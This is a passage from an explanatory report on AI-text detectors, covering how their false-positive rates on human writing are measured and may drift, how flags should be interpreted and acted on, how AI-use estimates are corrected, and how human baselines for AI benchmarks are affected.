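Commercial detectors rarely mistake older human text for AI writing. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. The passages came from 99 well-known writers with a large body of freely available work, and a coding agent checked each passage against a dated source from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4 percent, and 16 of those were among the 165 fiction passages.

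If the 495 passages were independent, finding no errors would mean that the true false-positive rate is probably below 0.6 percent. But each writer supplied five passages, and a detector that misjudges one of them may misjudge the others. If the detector always classified all five the same way, the test would amount to a sample of 99, and the rate could be as high as 3 percent. The test also used established authors, who differ from the students and job applicants whose writing people often check.

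The larger limitation is that all the passages predate 2022, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for people writing in 2026, whose habits may have changed. Some passages might also have been in a detector's training data, since developers collect human text from the same period.

Other checks have the same limitation. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark whose human writing also predates 2022. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors rarely gave an "AI" label to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT. However, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results, so a false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which results count as flags.

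Low error rates for two commercial products don't extend to detectors in general. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors mislabelled up to 78 percent of human text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT was released. On the same documents, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They used one fixed threshold for all 13, so the rates near 100 percent may be largely due to a threshold that didn't suit those detectors.

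Their comparison of manuscripts before and after editing depends less on that choice. Professional editors revised each manuscript, and company policy forbade them from using AI to rewrite it. After editing, the false-positive rate of the detector MAGE fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while that of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. A change in human style can therefore make one detector more accurate and another less accurate, so testing one detector cannot replace testing another.

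### Tests on recent writing

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, so a fresh sample of web pages cannot serve as human text. Very few tests use recent writing with good evidence that people wrote it.

The supervised essays from Middlebury College come close, at least those the control group wrote without online resources. Pangram's rate of 0.3 percent on them is encouraging, but the essays were all written by undergraduates at one college, about a technical topic they had studied the week before.

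Rajendhran and colleagues gave 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members outlines of model-written stories, but not the stories themselves. The participants then wrote 50 stories in person. Pangram 4 flagged four of them, or 8 percent, while ProseLens and another detector flagged none. With only 50 stories, the true rate at which Pangram 4 flags such writing could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent.

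People wrote these stories recently, but a model supplied the plots, and a detector may have responded to those plots. Also, no comparison group wrote from the same outlines before ChatGPT. The result shows that even a very good detector can flag recent human stories, but it doesn't show that drift is the reason.

The latest and broadest evidence comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave general-purpose models one text at a time, without web access or sample texts for comparison, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models estimated how much of the prose AI had written, and the researchers classified a text as AI-written if that share was at least half.

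Recent chatbots vary in how well they detect AI writing. On 9,687 English documents the researchers trusted to be human, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. On the 50 stories people wrote from AI outlines, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon made no mistakes about the prose, and Pangram 4.1 flagged 4 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, flagged 44 percent of those stories, compared with about 14 percent of texts whose ideas and prose were both human.

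Desai and colleagues then tried 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the test. Of the 812 that Pangram 4.1 labelled as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about four (0.5 percent) as AI. That is a much higher rate than on the trusted documents, and human drift could be one reason. But nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so Gemini may have caught AI text that Pangram missed. Like other filters based on style, Pangram also leaves out journalists whose own writing it mistakes for AI.

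Authorship is also uncertain in the editing service's records after 2022. Park and colleagues found that editing moved MAGE's scores only about a quarter as far as it had before, and they suggest that contemporary writing has become more like the detectors' training data. The smaller shift could also be due to clients who used a chatbot before sending in their manuscripts.

Desai and colleagues also found that the models can often identify a human writer. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author for 92 percent of stories by writers it said it knew well, but for none of the 91 stories by writers unknown to it. A model that recognises a famous author can answer "human" without judging the style. A test that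 uses well-known writers, as Epoch AI's does, could therefore make a chatbot look more reliable than it would be for the nurse.

Dates in a text could give a similar clue. In 9.5 percent of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. To test whether dates affected the verdicts, the researchers changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. For each of Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. Dates therefore don't explain these three models' strong results, but the check is simple enough to run on any detector.

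### A test plan

A tester should first fix the detector's version, its threshold and the labels that count as a flag, then run it on human texts from several dates, such as 2016, 2021 and 2026. Archived copies can supply the older texts, but the newest need to be written under supervision or come with another good record of how they were written. The genre, length and task should be as similar as possible across the dates. Using unpublished texts and removing dates also helps prevent a model from identifying the writer or the year.

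Two older dates are better than one because they show whether the false-positive rate was already changing before ChatGPT. The following figures are invented:

| Human texts | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, first language | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Student essays, second language | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Forum answers | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The rate among first-language students began rising after 2021, so uptake is a plausible cause. Among second-language students the rate is high but hasn't changed, which suggests that the detector's training data never included enough writers like them. The rate for forum answers was already rising before ChatGPT, so at least part of the drift has another cause. Averaging the three rows would hide these differences.

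The best detector for a collection of texts may depend on their genre. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university websites, but more on .com sites.

The tester could check whether uptake caused the rise in student essays by comparing what people wrote before November 2022 with what the same people write now under supervision.

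The number of texts limits how many groups a tester can divide the results into. If a detector flags none of 300 texts by 300 different people, its false-positive rate is probably below 1 percent. To reliably detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent, a tester needs about 770 texts from each date. At the Middlebury experiment's cost of about $63 per student, collecting the 770 newest texts would cost nearly $50,000 for a single group, not counting staff. Most testers will have to choose a few groups, and they should start with the people a false accusation would hurt most.

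If the false-positive rate is too high, the tester can adjust the threshold using one part of the human sample and measure the new rate on another. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) did this for Kazakh, and false flags fell from 76 to 8 per 1,000 human passages. The sample was small, so the true new rate could be as high as 37 per 1,000. The detector still caught 98.8 percent of text from the models whose output it was trained on, but only 83.5 percent from other models.

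Since a stricter threshold lets more AI text through, the test should also include text that current models have written for the same tasks. A detection rate measured on ordinary AI output won't hold for AI text that people have deliberately disguised.

Several events should prompt a new test:

- **The developer updates the detector.** Pangram reports that version 3.3 had a lower false-positive rate overall, but a slightly higher one for human text that had gone through Google Translate.
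- **A company releases a major new language model.** When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34 percent of the abstracts it wrote as AI or AI-assisted. The rate improved significantly after an update in May. Pangram itself reported detecting 99.5 percent of GPT 5.4's text, perhaps because it tested different kinds of text.
- **The detector gets a new use.** A test on university essays gives little information about job applications, another language or much shorter texts.
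- **The share of flagged texts jumps.** More people may be using AI, or people's own writing may have changed. Only new texts known to be human can show whether the false-positive rate has risen.

Even if none of these events happens, the tester should collect a new human sample about once a year, because human writing can change without a visible event.

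## Interpreting a detector's result for one text or a whole collection

The chance that AI wrote a flagged text depends on how common AI text is among the texts checked, as well as on the detector's false-positive rate. For a whole collection, researchers usually want to estimate how common AI text is. Both calculations use the false-positive rate, so both go wrong if people's writing has changed since that rate was measured.

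### How many flags are wrong

Suppose the forum where the nurse posted runs 10,000 answers through its detector. AI wrote 1,000 of them, and the detector flags 95 percent of these, or 950. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, it also flags 45 of the 9,000 human answers, so 4.5 percent of its 995 flags are wrong. If human drift raises the false-positive rate to 3 percent, the detector flags 270 human answers, and 22 percent of its 1,220 flags are wrong, even though the number of AI answers hasn't changed.

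The same rise in the false-positive rate does much more harm where AI use is rare:

| Share of texts that AI wrote | Wrong flags at a false-positive rate of 0.5% | Wrong flags at a false-positive rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 76% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3% |

The reason is easier to see in odds:

correct flags / wrong flags = (AI texts / human texts) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

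A sixfold rise in the false-positive rate divides the odds that a flag is correct by six, whatever the share of AI text. If AI wrote half of the texts, the odds fall from 190:1 to about 32:1, and nearly all flags are still correct. If AI wrote 1 percent of the texts, the odds fall from 1.9:1 to about 0.3:1, so most flags are wrong.

The share of AI text varies so much between settings that a figure from one is of little use in another. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that 56 percent of applicants to an American master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled as AI-written, although the programme forbids using AI. The figure was 69.3 percent for international applicants and 38.6 percent for domestic ones. By the arithmetic above, a flag is more likely to be right for an international applicant's essay than for a domestic applicant's.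 But acting on that difference would mean requiring less evidence against an honest international applicant because of what other people did. An honest writer's risk of being wrongly flagged is the detector's false-positive rate, regardless of how many others use AI.

That risk adds up for applicants to this programme, who each write five essays. If the detector's errors were independent, an honest applicant would have a 2.5 percent chance of at least one wrong flag at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, and a 14 percent chance at 3 percent. But the errors probably cluster, because someone whose style resembles AI writing in one essay is likely to write the same way in the next. Fewer applicants then get a wrong flag, but those who do may get several, and a reader could mistake a second flag for confirmation of the first.

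A second detector gives better confirmation if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, one trained on labelled examples and one that measures predictability. Both flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Because that was only 0.3 percent of pages, agreement between the two was strong evidence of AI writing at the time. It may be weaker evidence now, because both detectors could flag the writing of a person who has picked up AI style.

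### What a score of 98 percent means

Schnell imagines an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated" for an essay. The number could mean a 98 percent chance that AI wrote the essay, which is the natural reading, but it could also be the share of sentences that look like AI, a rank within some reference collection, or a model's internal score converted to a percentage. Even if it is a probability, it depends on how common AI text was in the data the developer used to calibrate the detector.

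The science blogger Janelle Shane got a similar number in late 2022, when she tested passages from her own 2019 book. She told NPR (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026) that one detector labeled a passage machine-written with 98.7 percent confidence. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania says this may happen because text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. An unpublished text would not be flagged for this reason.

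Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, estimates how much of a submission is AI-generated. According to Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026), Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University tested the detector on 81 essays and found that it flagged none of the fully human ones. When AI had written 15 to 40 percent of the words, the score was often too high, and when AI had written 70 to 100 percent, it was consistently too low. A score of 30 percent is therefore only a rough estimate of how much of an essay AI wrote, not the probability that the student cheated.

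Schnell also separates several conclusions that people tend to confuse. A text may resemble AI output without coming from a model. If a model produced some of the words, someone still has to show that this person used it and that doing so broke the rules. A detector could correctly flag the work of a student who did nothing wrong, because the course allows AI to correct grammar.

### Who receives the wrong flags

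Concern that detectors misclassify second-language writers' work goes back to a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which 89 of 91 essays by such writers were flagged by at least one of seven detectors. Having ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary made the detectors less likely to flag them, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61.3 to 11.6 percent.

Newer tests have found less evidence that detectors disadvantage non-native writers. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found no sign of such a disadvantage. The study of admissions essays found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Turnitin has reported a difference only for texts under 300 words. But Park and colleagues found that openly available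 detectors still vary enormously on non-native writing. The study of admissions essays also used essays from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether second-language writers have since picked up more AI style than others and now face a higher false-positive rate.

Researchers have studied other groups less. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. It flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5 percent of the rest. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The difference is small, and the detector was built in 2019 to recognise a much older model, so the result is weak evidence about current products. They also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted, which may have hidden part of a real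 difference.

Whether a student is accused of using AI depends on teachers as well as detectors. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 percent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't separate detectors' errors from teachers' suspicions. Even a detector with the same false-positive rate for everyone would lead to unequal accusations if teachers checked some students more than others.

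A detector's flag can hurt professional writers even without a formal accusation. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had told her several detectors flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself and believes the flags lost her the chance to write a full book proposal. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, and sometimes leaves out commas so that the inconsistency will look human. If many writers do the same, detector flags will also cause human writing to drift.

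Several literary prizes faced this problem in 2026. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Its author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, denied using AI. The prize's investigators spent a month examining drafts and timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand.

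*The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as human. But a detector that makes no errors on 25 stories could still have a false-positive rate as high as 11 percent. Most of those authors also won before ChatGPT existed, so their stories cannot show whether the rate rises when people start to write like AI. Other tests put Pangram's rate on older texts far lower, which gave the magazine a reason to ask about the story. But the investigators could examine how Kundizeza had written it, which a detector cannot do.

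The number of stories that people check matters too. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, anyone who runs 200 human stories through a detector should expect about one wrong flag, and a news report will mention only that one. According to NPR, all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the accusations racist. NPR also notes that most studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English writing, but those studies don't address who decides which authors to check.

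### From a flag to a decision

Detector companies acknowledge that their tools make mistakes. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that errors are more likely when there is little text to evaluate. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that a result "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation" between teachers and students. He said that Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20 percent and tests its detector to keep false positives under 1 percent, accepting that it will miss some AI text.

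Even a false positive rate of 1 percent produces many wrong flags at a large university. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) explains why Washington State University ended its contract with Turnitin. Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of work there in autumn 2024, so a rate of 1 percent would mean somewhat fewer than 1,485 wrong flags, since AI wrote some of the work. Students also could not see the results before their instructors did, so they could not raise a problem first.

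Some flags lead to a formal hearing. Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes a student at Adelphi University who received an official violation, after a hearing, for an essay that Turnitin had scored at 100 percent. He then sued the university. At Washington State, a third of the hearing board's AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of not responsible because the instructor's only evidence was a detector's result. That finding doesn't mean the students were innocent.

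Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires an instructor to gather evidence, notify the student and try to meet them, then report a violation if one more likely than not occurred. In the forum example with a false-positive rate of 3 percent, 78 percent of flags are right, so a flag alone would meet that standard. But more than a fifth of the people found responsible on that basis would be honest, which is a good reason for the university's rule that a detector's result can't be the only evidence.

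Further evidence can change the odds a great deal. Suppose honest writers are ten times as likely as AI users to be able to produce convincing drafts. If a writer produces them, the odds that AI wrote the text fall from 950:270 to 95:270, and the probability from 78 to 26 percent. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure, but the calculation shows why drafts can outweigh a flag. The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* also cites drafts, time-stamped documents and notes as grounds for clearing the prize's winners.

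A conversation with the student can also provide evidence. Schnell suggests asking why they chose a particular example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. He warns that the answers also depend on time pressure and verbal fluency, which could put second-language students at a disadvantage again. Understanding the essay also doesn't prove that the student wrote it, since a student can study a chatbot's essay before the meeting.

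An editor with thousands of submissions can't interview every author. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That protects a writer's reputation, but an honest writer rejected because of a flag may never learn why or get a chance to respond.

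### Correcting the share of AI text in a collection

For a collection, a researcher can allow for a detector's errors without knowing which flags are wrong. If AI wrote a share *s* of the texts, the flags come partly from AI texts and partly from human ones:

flagged share = *s* × detection rate + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate

Solving for *s* gives the true share:

*s* = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

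Researchers call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. Suppose a detector flags 15 percent of a forum's answers and catches 95 percent of AI text. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, the true share of AI answers is 0.14/0.94, or 14.9 percent. If the rate is 8 percent, the true share is 0.07/0.87, or 8.0 percent. A researcher who measured a false-positive rate of 1 percent on answers from 2021 and didn't notice that it had since risen to 8 percent would report almost twice the true share.

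The correction also shows how far to trust individual flags. About 6 percent of flags are wrong in the first case and about 49 percent in the second, even though the moderators would see the same number of flagged answers in both.

When AI wrote little of a collection, each unnoticed percentage point in the detector's false-positive rate adds nearly one point to the estimated share of AI text. The error is larger with a weak detector, because its detection rate is closer to its false-positive rate. On test texts in languages other than English, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 36 percent of AI text. At that detection rate, one unnoticed point of false positives can add almost three points to the estimate.

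Small tests leave the correction uncertain even without drift. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a different classifier, which wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1 to 9 percent. In the forum example, that range alone would put the share of AI text from 14.9 down to 7.0 percent. The paper repeats the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates to get a range of estimates. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which the paper sets to zero.

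The false-positive rate should also be measured on the same kind of text as the collection. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. They suspect that website templates triggered many of the errors. A researcher who subtracted only 1 percent would wrongly estimate that 27.5 percent of the mixed-language pages were AI text.

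### How human drift affects published estimates

Many studies estimate the share of AI text in a collection with a method by Liang and colleagues that doesn't flag individual texts. It works like the earlier calculation with "crucial" but uses many words. Ren and colleagues trained this method on research abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later human-written abstracts. The estimated share of AI sentences rose from 2.3 percent in 2010 to 15.1 percent in 2020. The true share was essentially zero in both years, so the rise came entirely from changes in how people wrote and what they wrote about.

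They then trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors gave an estimate of growth in AI use over three times as high as the detector that adapts to unlabelled recent text. Pangram's estimate was close to the adapted detector's. Nobody knows the true figure, but Ren and colleagues think it is nearer the lower estimates. Their experiment on older text supports this, because the fixed detectors' estimates rose there while the adapted detector's stayed stable. However, the adapted detector misses more AI text than the fixed ones, and Pangram has missed text from newly released models, so the lower estimates could be somewhat too low.

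*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested Liang and colleagues' method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The method attributed 13.1 percent of review papers and 1.9 percent of other papers to AI, whereas Pangram flagged none. Without a correction, review papers would seem to contain much more AI text than other papers even if nobody had used AI for either. Elazar and Antoniak therefore corrected each group's results using its own false-positive rate, and still found more AI text in review papers in 2025 (28.2 percent) than in other papers (18.9 percent).

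Their correction keeps false-positive rates at 2020–2022 levels, so it can't remove the effect of later drift. But that effect would have to be very large to explain the growth they found. Their corrected estimate for non-review papers rose from 6.2 percent in 2023 to 18.9 percent in 2025, and an unnoticed three-point rise in the false-positive rate would account for only about two and a half points of that increase. Pangram's figures rose even more steeply, from 2.7 to 23.3 percent. A method can also miss a growing amount of AI text, so drift doesn't make every published estimate too high.

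Visokay and colleagues try to allow for drift directly. They estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, using a statistical model in which the detectors' error rates can change after 2021. They assume that large changes are unlikely. For English pages, this leaves room for the false-positive rate of 4.5 percent to fall to about 2 percent or rise to about 11 percent. They acknowledge that, within a given type of page, they can't use the data to distinguish a change in error rates from a change in the amount of AI text. In their main model, the rates change only once and then stay the same, so if people gradually took up AI style, the model could count some of this as growth in AI text.

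An estimate of a few percent from a method with a fixed reference may therefore be entirely error, especially if the study covers the first months after ChatGPT's release. An estimate of 25 percent is much harder to attribute to error alone. Comparisons between years or groups need particular care, because a difference in false-positive rates can look like a difference in AI use. Lee's test on years before ChatGPT also helps with comparisons between years. If a method trained on text from 2015 finds growth in AI use by 2021, the researcher knows roughly how much false growth to expect over six years, but not how much people's adoption of AI style has added since.

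### Rules for reporting a result

Besides the detector's version and settings, a report should state the date, kind and number of the human texts behind the false-positive rate. For a collection, it should give the share before and after correction, and show how the answer changes if the false-positive rate has risen. In the forum example, a researcher could write:

*The detector flagged 15 percent of the answers from 2026. Corrected with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, measured on 500 answers from 2021, the share of AI text is 14.9 percent. If that rate has risen to 8 percent, the share is 8.0 percent.*

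Anyone reporting a detector's result for a single text should state what the score measures and not present it as the probability that AI wrote the text. They can also state how many wrong flags to expect when AI use is low and when it is high, as in the table above.

### Rules for acting on a result

1. Before checking anything, decide whether the check is worthwhile. If AI use is rare and an accusation would do serious harm, most of the people flagged may be honest, and it may be better not to use a detector at all.
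2. Check everybody's work or a random sample. Checking only the people who seem suspicious adds the checker's prejudices to the detector's errors.
3. Treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence, and never as sufficient grounds for a penalty. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* applies the same principle to every kind of evidence, and expects no single item to stand alone.
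4. Show the person the result and ask how they wrote the text, including what help they had. Compare the answer with what the rules allowed.
5. Ask for drafts, notes and version histories, but don't treat their absence as proof. Many people write in one sitting and keep nothing, and the nurse would have had no reason to save a draft of a forum answer.
6. Don't count several flags on the same person's work, or flags from similar detectors, as independent evidence.
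7. Give the person a way to appeal to somebody who did not make the first decision.
8. Record how each case ended and what the evidence was. If the share of flagged people who can show how they wrote their texts starts to rise, the false-positive rate may have risen too, and the detector needs a new test.

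## Running a human baseline for a benchmark

When a report says a model beats "humans", it can mean people working without AI, people working with the tools they normally use now, or people before chatbots existed. Each meaning can give a different score, so researchers need to choose one before they recruit anybody, and readers need to know which one they chose.

| Meaning of "human" | How to measure it | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
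|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | Test people today and forbid AI | The model scores higher than people working alone | Replacing staff with the model would improve results |
| People as they now work | Test people today with their usual tools | The model alone does better than staff who can use AI | The model knows more than people do |
| People before AI | Use answers or work from before November 2022 | Models have moved closer to a fixed human standard | The model is as good as people are today |

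A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions should compare it with its nurses as they now work, including any chatbots they use. A psychologist who compares how people and models reason needs people working without AI help. The common advice to give people the same tools as the model doesn't guarantee this, since a search engine may show them AI-written summaries.

A human baseline that reflects how people work now can also rise as AI improves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. If employees use AI, each better model may raise the standard for the next one. Models could then fail such a test every year even while getting much better at the work.

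Forbidding AI during a test doesn't recreate a human baseline from 2021. Before ChatGPT, people who worked without AI hadn't been influenced by it either. Someone who works without it in 2026 may still have picked up its style, or be out of practice at working alone.

### Model-written answers in the human sample

Suppose graders score written answers to health questions from 0 to 100. People average 60 and the model 80, so the true gap is 20 points. But a model wrote 30 percent of the "human" answers, and these also average 80. The baseline is then

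0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66

and the gap appears to be only 14 points. In general, if a share *q* of the human answers came from the tested model,

measured gap = (1 − *q*) × true gap

The same dilution happens when people are better than the model. If people score 80 and the model scores 60, the baseline falls to 74 and the gap again shrinks from 20 to 14. In both cases, AI-written answers make the model's score look closer to people's than it is.

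A researcher who knows *q* can recover the true human average by subtracting the model's part and dividing by the human share, which gives (66 − 0.3 × 80)/0.7, or 60. At the 1 percent rate of AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 19.8, so dilution is a serious problem on some platforms and negligible on others.

The calculation assumes that participants used the model under test, but they often use another one. Suppose a small new model scores 65, above the true human average of 60. If 30 percent of the human answers came from a stronger chatbot that scores 80, the baseline is 66 and the small model appears to score below people. The correction then requires the stronger chatbot's score, which the researcher may not know. Participants who check and improve a chatbot's answers could also score higher than either people or the chatbot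 alone.

Uptake can produce the same baseline of 66 without any AI-written answers. If graders reward clear headings and full explanations, and people have learned to write this way from chatbots, their answers may now average 66 instead of 60. Data cleaning can't undo this change, because the people have changed. Removing answers that sound like AI would lower the average, but only by discarding honest participants.

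A smaller supervised group, given the same instructions, time and resources as the main group, can help to tell the two causes apart. It should average about 60 if dilution raised the baseline and about 66 if uptake did. Whether the higher score needs correcting depends on which people "human" refers to. If uptake raised the score, 66 is accurate for unaided people today but too high for people before AI.

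### People who don't want to work without AI

Forbidding AI also affects who takes part. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on programmers. In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The new experiment began that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

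This time, the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). In February 2026, METR judged these estimates unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

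METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. It concluded from interviews and surveys that the main reason was that developers now expected more help from AI. The experiment didn't vary pay separately, so it can't show how many of them would have worked without AI for $150 an hour.

One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Avoiding such tasks biases an unaided baseline. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take 4 hours with or without AI, and the other four take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand.

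| Tasks in the experiment | Average time by hand | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Only the six that the developer is willing to do by hand | 4 hours | 4 hours |

If the developer holds back the four slow tasks, people without AI look more than twice as fast as they are, and AI seems to save no time. Any model compared with this baseline would look worse than it should. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low too. It notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include some of the most enthusiastic AI users.

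Losing those people could bias a baseline in either direction. The baseline would be too high if they have become dependent on AI, because the people who remain are unusually good at working without it, but too low if the keenest AI users are also the best programmers. A researcher could find out which by asking everyone invited, including those who decline, about their experience and usual AI use.

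Most benchmarks avoid part of the problem by giving everyone the same tasks. METR is considering such a design, along with shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among participants, since developers assigned to work without AI would have to give it up entirely.

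### Comparing new models with older human work

Researchers can avoid recruiting people for each new test by comparing every model with the same stored human work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and web games. Each project includes a client's brief, any input files and a professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where they decide the client would.

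The best agent reached 2.5 percent in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than a year later. With 240 projects, chance could move the newer score by about 4.6 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the rise. Changes in how freelancers work can't explain it either, because the human side of the comparison stayed the same.

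The agents' working conditions did change, however. In the 2025 test, an average attempt cost $2.34. In the later test, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The rising score therefore reflects the combined progress of models, tools and budgets. This makes it useful for measuring automation, but it doesn't show how much the models improved on their own.

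The human work is fixed, but it doesn't clearly represent what people produced before AI. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and an average of 2,341 hours worked on the platform. They bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each and confirmed that the freelancers had the right to sell them. Reviewers then checked that each project was complete and that the finished work met the brief. They vetted quality carefully, but the process didn't include a check on whether the freelancers had used AI.

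Most of the projects with a known date came from the five years before the paper, so freelancers may have finished some of them after ChatGPT's release. A freelancer might have used an image generator to help make a logo, for example. The baseline is best described as professional work that clients would accept, collected by 2025, with unknown AI use. Because any AI contribution to the baseline is fixed, the index is more useful for tracking progress than for comparing AI with unaided people.

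A score of 15.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model matches 2026 freelancers on that share of projects, because freelancers who use the newest tools may now deliver better work, or the same work faster. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories from the index because AI could already do many of those projects, and they excluded jobs that involve talking to clients. The first exclusion probably makes the automation rate too low as an estimate for all remote work, and the second probably makes it too high.

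The evaluators' standards can also change, even when the human work is stored. They judge as a reasonable client would, and clients who can get a decent logo from a chatbot for almost nothing may come to expect more from a professional. The organisers could check for this by mixing some AI work from 2025 into a new round of judging and seeing whether the verdicts change. An automated judge isn't yet a good substitute for human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one that ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent.

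### Tests of whether a model seems human

On most benchmarks, a change in people affects only the human baseline, but it can also affect the model's score if the benchmark measures how human the model seems. The best-known example is the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a person chats by text and tries to tell human from machine.

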